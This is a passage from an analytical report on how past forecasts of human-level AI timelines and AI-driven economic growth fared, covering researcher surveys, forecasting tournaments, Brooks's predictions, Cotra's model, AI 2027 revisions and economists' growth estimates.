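So the preference for about 20 years was strongest among futurists and people working on AGI, who may have chosen the subject because they expected AGI soon. People who publish predictions may also expect AGI sooner than their peers do. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that cleaned up the same data, found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements, though the difference varied widely between surveys.

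AI Impacts also found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and the number of years from then to the predicted date. Forecasters had therefore moved the date later about as fast as time passed. This is a weak test, though, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

A forecast that always puts human-level AI the same number of years away isn't necessarily mistaken. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 years is 0.966^20, or 50%, so the date by which this person thinks it has an even chance of arriving is always 20 years away. The belief becomes harder to defend as the years pass. If the annual chance had really been 3.4% since 1950, there was only a 9% chance of reaching 2020 without human-level AI.

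It is too early to judge how accurate the forecasts in the collection are, because their median date is 2030. Armstrong and Sotala expected most of them to be poor, since forecasters get almost no feedback and AI may need new insights. People can often predict the result of steady work, such as cheaper computer chips, but rarely the date of a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, and guessed from its age that nobody was about to prove it. Their guess held for 14 years, until mathematicians used AI to produce a proof in November 2026.

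### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask and put the same question to everyone. Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, has led the largest series. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), compare three surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked when two things would have a 50% chance of being feasible:

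- "High-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- "Full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

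Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the table shows the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

The gap of about 70 years between tasks and occupations makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but one possible cause is that respondents to the occupations question first had to think about particular jobs, including surgeon and whichever job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

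A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, respondents who named the year in which machines would reach a given probability of doing every task put the 50% date 17 years away. Those who gave the probability for particular years put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, because even the later 2023 date was earlier than the combined date from 2022. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the date had moved by only one year.

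In 2016 respondents expected AI to write a history essay good enough for a high grade at school by about 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could by then. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for automating surgeons, shop assistants and truck drivers, but an earlier date for automating AI researchers. The experts apparently overestimated progress in physical work compared with progress in thinking and writing.

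Of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Part of this shift was automatic, because respondents in 2022 could not give a date before 2022. Any task that the 2016 respondents had expected sooner was bound to move later, even if AI had already done it. The shift is therefore weaker evidence of excessive optimism than it looks.

Alexander jokes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts whom Grace asked. That gives the experts too much credit, since researchers changed their forecast dates so much once the revolution was visible. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

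### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a cleaner test because participants gave probabilities for precise, near-term questions. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed their forecasts in teams, with prizes for accuracy and good arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

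| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results in the table were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But they weren't independent, since language models improved faster than expected and this could explain all four. It is therefore fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four.

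The experts did better on AI, but this doesn't prove that experts forecast technology better in general. The tournament also asked about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much. Experts in both fields expected more change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

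Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which these methods work well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and may have beaten assuming no change, but did not beat extending the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Doing well on the short-term AI questions therefore does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

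*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the same participants' forecasts about AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered. The median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer difficult questions in many fields, write programs at the level of a job interview and learn a particular video game quickly.

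These long-range answers were not very consistent. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In a survey soon after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the economy as much as that would. The second question used a stricter definition but allowed 20 more years. Groups with good forecasting records also differed from each other. Samotsvety, another successful group, gave a 31% chance by 2030 of a system that could pass a demanding Turing test.

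### Forecasts made since 2025

More recent forecasters knew about ChatGPT and its successors, and some of them did better. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median respondent expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030.

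Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared respondents who expected AGI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and the two groups were about equally accurate. They agreed on how quickly test scores would rise but disagreed about what would follow, so a year of accurate test-score forecasts is not evidence for 2030 over a later date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel has underestimated AI progress in programming. Its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the problems change every quarter, and a later set might be harder.

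In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the testing organisation METR reported on 8 May, before the survey closed, that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours, so most of the growth that experts expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

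### Driverless cars and Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Forecasts of driverless cars, by contrast, were too early. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels for taxi services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither forecast came true. General Motors suspended its driverless taxi service, Cruise, in 2023 and closed it in December 2024.

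The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected such delays. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Most were of the form "no earlier than" a given year, and some also had a latest year. Brooks (2019) set out the rules in his first scorecard. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he wrote that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

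Brooks's scoring favours pessimists. If he says something won't happen before 2028 and it takes until 2060, he counts the prediction as accurate, though in 2019 he said he might eventually mark such cases as too optimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right, but that share is also consistent with a forecast of 2035. "No earlier than" dates are useful for resisting hype, but they aren't estimates of when something will happen.

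Brooks said there would be no driverless taxi service before 2032 that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere within part of a city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, already appears to offer one. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) doesn't accept this as a miss, because remote staff can tell the cars what to do when they get stuck. He marks such cases as "hemming and hawing". His point about the technology is fair, since in 2019 he had excluded cars that people operated remotely. But Waymo's staff give instructions and don't steer, and passengers get a taxi with no driver. If that counts as driverless, he was at least six years too pessimistic.

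Brooks did better on how fast driverless taxis would spread. He predicted that they would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks also expected the next big thing in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research already published when he made the prediction. Language models fit this well, but he admits he had no idea it would be them.

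Driverless cars arrived later than forecast and high test scores earlier, partly because driving requires greater reliability. A model can get a high score on a test while failing one question in ten, but a car has to cope with nearly everything that happens on the road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but so many of the cars sent staff requests for confirmation that they blocked the streets. AGI forecasts based on test scores may be too early for the same reason, at least for jobs in which rare mistakes have serious consequences.

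### Cotra's biological anchors

Some forecasters have tried to replace intuition with a model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a draft report that estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take, using comparisons with biology.
2. Forecast how far better algorithms will reduce that amount.
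3. Forecast the price of computation and how much a developer would spend on it.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The first step is the most uncertain. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have performed around 10^41. If the amount of computation developers could afford grew tenfold every two years, it would take 34 years to go from 10^24 operations to 10^41. Cotra gave each comparison a weight and combined them into one distribution.

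Her median date was 2050, and two years later she changed it to 2040. By then, developers had used more than 10^24 operations to train a single model without producing transformative AI. This counts against a simple version of the first comparison. She had given that comparison little weight.

The other steps also matter a great deal. Hadshar describes a version of the model that keeps Cotra's estimate of the required computation but uses some of the tournament superforecasters' figures in the later steps. In that version, the chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI becomes about 2080. The model helps show why people disagree, but using it still requires judgement. Neither 2040 nor 2050 has arrived, so the only evidence so far is that Cotra soon thought her first date was too late.

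### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses humans. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a reputation for foresight. In 2021 he had written a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander calls that story a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed, though he also worked on *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge.

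Many newspapers treated 2027 as the expected date for AGI in *AI 2027*, but it was the single most likely year. The median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, can be much later. For example, if someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and smaller chances in each of the next twenty years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is much later. The table shows median dates for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The dates up to January 2026 are from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and those for April are from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and a discussion below it.

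| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Good forecasters revise their dates, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If Lifland had expected in 2021 to move his date earlier, he should have moved it at once. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his date earlier five times in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would have been 1 in 32. His early forecasts were therefore probably too late, and in 2022 he said that he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests. Since April 2025 both men have moved their dates later and then earlier again, so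 their latest revisions show no clear bias.

The AI Futures Project also compared the scenario with events, and in about August 2026 it estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measure. The forecast that AI would automate much of programming in early 2026 did well. The scenario also had China merging its AI companies' work into a national effort by the middle of the year, but there was no sign of that. The project considers its biggest error to be overestimating how much the public's interest in AI would grow, since a survey it used showed hardly any growth.

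In the same update, the AI Futures Project estimated when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Each of its three methods extrapolates a different trend: the length of tasks AI can do, AI companies' revenue, or how much AI speeds up programmers.

For the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires 20 times normal speed. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Based on an experiment by METR, he regards a speed-up of 1.04 as a rough lower limit. From there, the gain must grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 44 months.

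All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs to each method with a rough answer in mind. They acknowledge that this may have biased them. Brendan Halstead, who made the forecasts with them, thought the model was too confident and lowered the chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

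The three also decided to assume in all later forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. They had not previously been clear whether they were assuming this, so part of any difference between their old and new dates may come from the change in assumption.

### AGI forecasts in late 2026

The table lists the main current forecasts, including several from earlier in the report, with each forecaster's definition of AGI. The survey of AI researchers is three years old, and the table does not include a later wave.

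| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks most people can | At least an even chance by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
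| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Affordable AI on sale that beats top professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk job | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

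Different definitions explain some of the spread. The researchers' definitions include physical work, which AI does badly, and the expert panel's definition requires a product that people can buy at a reasonable price. But Hassabis's definition is at least as demanding as the panel's on mental ability, and his date is about 20 years earlier, so he and the panel's median expert must also disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

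Hassabis knows about unreleased models, but he runs a company that benefits if people expect AGI soon. The panel's members have less inside knowledge, and they have twice expected progress in programming to come later than it did. That is a reason to move their AGI date somewhat earlier, but the 2025 survey doesn't show how much earlier, because respondents who gave early dates predicted the test scores as well as those who gave late ones. The median panel expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes before 2100, which implies roughly a 20% chance overall. AGI by the end of 2029 would therefore surprise most of the panel. If it hasn't arrived by then, Hassabis's forecast will have been too early.

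## Economists' current forecasts of AI's effects

Some people who expect AGI soon also expect it to transform the economy quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to 10 to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Most economists expect far less. Karger and colleagues found that the median economist forecasts American growth of 2.5% a year, and only 3.5% in the late 2040s even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but we can check the reasoning behind them.

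### The 2026 survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In most of their results, they combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents first forecast growth, employment and inequality in the United States without assuming anything about AI. They then gave a probability for each of three scenarios for the end of 2030, and made the same forecasts again on the assumption that each scenario had come true:

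- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do nearly all programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can reduce years of research to months or days.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, which separates beliefs about capability from beliefs about economic effects. The table gives the median forecasts. The participation rate, now about 62%, is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

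| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

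If AI progresses rapidly, the median forecast for the late 2040s among economists and AI experts together is about 4%. In that scenario, economists' forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than their main forecasts do, but economists expect the median household's income to be only 7% higher. They expect owners of capital to receive more of the gains, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

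In the rapid scenario, economists expect participation to fall from 62% to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall to AI. They compared this scenario with the slow one, in which economists expect 59.2%. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the seven-point fall, or about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. This comparison treats the fall in the slow scenario as the result of ageing and other causes unrelated to AI. But the Congressional Budget Office, which also allows for ageing, projects a rate of about 62% in 2050. If the office is right about everything except AI, then AI would account for nearly all of the fall in the rapid scenario.

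The 55% figure also depends on how Karger and colleagues weighted the answers. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so answers from more experienced and North American participants count for more. Without the weights, the economists' median for participation in the rapid scenario is 58%, and their median for growth is 4.0%.

Evidence about AI's effect on jobs is mixed so far. One American study that Karger and colleagues cite found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found similar falls, but they were not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI.

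### How much of the scenarios had arrived by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had already surpassed parts of the slow scenario, four years before the scenario's date. But it was much further ahead in intellectual work than in physical work.

| | Slow scenario | Moderate scenario | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Half of one-day freelance jobs | Nearly all jobs of up to five days | Often completes jobs of a day or more |
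| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories that make rapid, incremental advances | Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis that can | Driverless taxis in some cities |
| Housework | Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Robots do it in any American home as fast as people | Short of the moderate scenario |

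A capability counts in the survey only if AI does the work about as reliably as a professional and for no more than a professional's pay in 2025. Programming probably still meets the slow scenario, because AI has to manage only half of the one-day jobs, and a programmer's day costs several hundred dollars. The moderate scenario is more doubtful because it requires nearly all five-day jobs. METR's best result in May 2026 fell far short of that, at about three hours with 80% reliability. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in August that AI still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond the slow scenario, but it doesn't show that AI can do ordinary research as cheaply and reliably as a scientist.

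The 39% chance that economists gave to slow progress therefore looks too high for programming and mathematics, though still reasonable for robots. Their opinions may already have been shifting during the survey. In a separate panel questioned in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Yet the two groups forecast nearly the same growth.

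### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compared 14 published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. The extra growth they expected from AI ranged from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points a year. He concluded that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues concluded instead that forecasters disagree mostly about the economics.

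Suppose two economists disagree only about how likely rapid AI progress is. Both expect growth of 5% with it and 2% without it, but one gives it a 40% chance and the other 10%, so their average forecasts are 3.2% and 2.3%. Their forecasts would also differ if they disagreed only about how much rapid progress would raise growth. If both gave it a 14% chance and expected 2% growth without it, but one expected 8% growth with it and the other 3%, their average forecasts would be 2.8% and 2.1%.

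To measure the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 and divided the variance, a measure of spread, into four parts:

- 78.7% was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
- 16.1% was disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario.
- 4.9% was each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
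- 0.3% was disagreement between economists about which scenario would happen.

Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that is about economic effects. The result for participation in 2050 is similar, at 39.7% compared with 0.2%.

This is good evidence about the economists in the survey, but it doesn't refute Cunningham. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a 7% to 20% chance. Since they thought it would add only about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes a growth forecast by about 0.13 points. If they had expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same difference would have changed the forecast by almost 4 points. Cunningham's collection includes models that predict growth that fast, so disagreement about capability could matter much more among the forecasts he compared.

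The scenarios also stop at 2030. One economist in the survey expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whichever scenario held in 2030, while others may have expected it to stall. This disagreement is about AI, but the method counts it as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different capabilities for the same scenario, but they think the effect was small because the written explanations were fairly consistent.

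Doubt about AI's abilities can't be the only reason for the economists' modest growth forecasts. Even when they assumed that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast was only one percentage point higher.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The lowest estimate in Cunningham's collection is Acemoglu's, from 2024. It relies on a rule called Hulten's theorem, which says that a small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of the economy. If a task makes up 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.1%. Acemoglu applied the rule to AI over ten years:

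1. About 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or make them much faster.
2. Firms can profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, which makes 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI reduces the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27% on average.
4. Labour is only part of the cost of a task. A share of about 57% reproduces his result: 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.71%.

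Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He lowered the ten-year figure to about 0.55% because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs because they are multiplied together. If half of all tasks were exposed, firms automated half of those, and AI halved their labour cost, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.57, or 7.1%, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his estimate with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs. Their median was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost as much as Acemoglu expected over a decade.

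Acemoglu's inputs also describe early AI models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) revises his calculation, assuming that AI keeps improving. In experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in AI models reduced task time by 8%. The revised gain is 20% over ten years, which is probably too high because the paper uses a 175% rise in productivity where Acemoglu used a cost saving. A worker who is 175% more productive saves only 64% of the labour cost of a task. Scaling the result down in proportion gives about 7%, still ten times Acemoglu's figure.

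According to an updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected when he made the estimate, but that firms were still slow to use them in production. He told Fortune (2026) in June that even widespread automation brings little gain if AI is only slightly better or cheaper than the workers it replaces. He thinks larger gains would come from AI that lets people do things they could not do before. His formula leaves out such new tasks and any inventions AI makes, so it is reasonable for estimating the savings from a known technology but not the effects of AGI.

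### How AI could cause explosive growth

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, but over the past 10,000 years the growth of the world economy has sped up enormously. Davidson offers one explanation for both facts. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better technology raised output again. This loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more computers, which can run more AI workers.

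Automating production would by itself make rapid growth possible. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by 2^(1/3) − 1, or 26%. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. The growth rate would be the share of output that people invest, times the annual output from each dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. If people invest 25% of output, each dollar of machines produces 40 cents a year, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, growth is 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 5% a year.

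Automating research as well would make growth accelerate. If AI researchers found ways to get 80 cents from each dollar of machines, growth would rise to 0.25 × 0.80 − 0.05, or 15%. The larger economy could then fund more AI researchers, who could raise the rate again. In today's economy, a single such improvement makes people richer but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate, because the number of workers can't grow as fast as output.

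Two models in Cunningham's collection illustrate how much AI could affect growth and wages. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that automating all work within 20 years would raise growth to about 18% a year, while wages would fall by about 85%. Epoch AI's model predicts growth of 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect the American economy to average that over the next ten years, so the result is a conditional projection and not his forecast.

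In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, physical limits and the possibility that consumers will prefer human-made goods. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was not justified. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%, if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

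### Bottlenecks and Baumol effects

The models that predict explosive growth usually assume that AI can eventually do almost everything. If some necessary work stays slow, that bottleneck can prevent endless acceleration, but growth can still rise well above its historical rate. Suppose every product requires several tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does 80% of the work at almost no cost. All the workers can move to the remaining 20%, so output can rise to 1/0.2, or five times its old level, but no further until someone automates the rest. A fivefold rise over 20 years would be growth of 8.4% a year, much faster than the economists in the survey expect.

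The economist William Baumol described a related effect. As some goods become cheaper to produce, people spend a growing share of their income on services whose productivity hardly improves. Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on care, and the quantities they buy always stay in the same proportion. If productivity grows by 10% a year in goods and not at all in care, the economy at first grows by almost 5% a year. After 20 years, goods make up only 13% of spending and growth has fallen to about 1.2%, even though productivity in goods still grows by 10% a year.

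*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones, who argues that bottlenecks in research, the steps that are hardest to improve, could limit how much AI speeds up the whole process. AI might design a drug in an hour, for example, but people would still have to test it on patients. The same review describes a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The disagreement is partly about whether a bottleneck would last for decades or only until the next improvement in AI.

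Bottlenecks also make it harder to estimate AI's effects from a list of tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that two occupations can have the same average exposure to AI but respond differently. If AI takes over a nurse's paperwork, the nurse can see more patients. An office that uses AI to draft reports may produce no more of them than before if only one person is allowed to approve them and that person can't read them as fast as AI drafts them.

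The economists' forecasts for jobs resemble Baumol's account. If progress is rapid, they expect care and service work to rise from 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57% in 2050. But in that scenario robots can do most physical tasks better than people by 2030, so these jobs would survive mainly where customers insist on a person, the law requires one, or robots are too scarce.

### Should economists rely on past growth?

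When economists in the survey explained why they expected modest growth, they most often mentioned the long delays before electricity, cars and computers raised productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and limited supplies of chips and energy. Karger and colleagues report that several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it.

The record gives this approach some support. American growth has been unusually steady through several major technologies, and statistical models in which growth returns to its average have given reasonable ranges 10 and 25 years ahead. Predictions in the 1960s that automation would soon break the pattern were wrong. The economists also do more than extend past trends. Most of the official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared with theirs put American growth at about 2% a year in 2025–29, and the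 two that reach the late 2040s put it at 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' forecast of 2.5% is therefore about half a point higher in this decade and about a point higher by the late 2040s. Their forecast for total factor productivity growth implies that by 2050 AI will raise it about as much as computers did in the late 1990s.

On the other hand, many economists who underestimated growth in the past also thought they were being realistic, including those who expected secular stagnation before the post-war boom. The past 150 years may also be the wrong reference class, because people did nearly all the thinking then, and in the rapid scenario they no longer need to. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data because the survey displayed it prominently beside each question.

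The forecasts for 2030 are easier to defend than those for 2050. Even very capable AI would need time to spread, so growth of 3.3% in the years to 2030 is plausible in the rapid scenario. But by the late 2040s, AI would have been better than people at most tasks for at least 14 years, and the economists' median forecast rises only to 3.5%. Slow adoption explains little of this unless AI takes as long to spread as electricity did. The expected fall in workforce participation after 2030 would reduce growth by less than 0.4 percentage points a year. The forecast is therefore reasonable only if there are lasting bottlenecks, strong regulation or other serious obstacles, and the history of growth is weak evidence of how strong these would be once machines could do most work.

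With rapid AI progress, the economists' median 80% interval for annual growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%, which leaves a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Erdil and Besiroglu give a 50% chance of explosive growth at some point before 2100, so the two views don't strictly contradict each other. But an economist who thought explosive growth was even 20% likely by the late 2040s, given rapid progress, would have needed an upper limit much higher than 7%.

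## Which errors recur and whether they carry over to AGI

Economists who expect modest growth after AGI assume that the past is still a good guide. Whether it is depends on which errors forecasters have repeated, and on whether the causes of those errors would persist once machines could do nearly all cognitive work. The table compares the main cases.

| Forecast | Horizon | Right | Wrong | Direction of error | Likely cause |
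|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevons, coal (1865) | Up to a century | Growth in coal use slowed, and coal became dearer | Prosperity continued | Too low for the economy, too high for coal if growth continued | Treated one input as the limit on the whole economy |
| Keynes (1930) | 100 years | Income | 15-hour week | Too much leisure | Overlooked new goods and the rising cost of time off |
| Hansen, stagnation (1938) | None given | Little | Population growth and mass unemployment | Too pessimistic | Missed the baby boom and high government spending |
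| Soviet Union or Japan overtakes the US (1960s to 1980s) | About 25 years | Both had grown fast | Neither overtook | Too fast | Extended catch-up growth |
| *The Triple Revolution* (1964) | None given | Fewer men in work | Mass unemployment | Too much, too soon | Machines could do only some tasks |
| Simon, machines (1960 or 1965) | 20 years | No mass unemployment | Machines able to do any work | At least 40 years too early | Nobody knew how to build them |
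| Automation commission (1966) | About 10 years | Number and type of jobs | Productivity | Too fast | Missed the slowdown of the 1970s |
| Kahn and Wiener (1967) | 33 years | Computers and communications | Most other technologies, income, hours | Too much | Other trends slowed |
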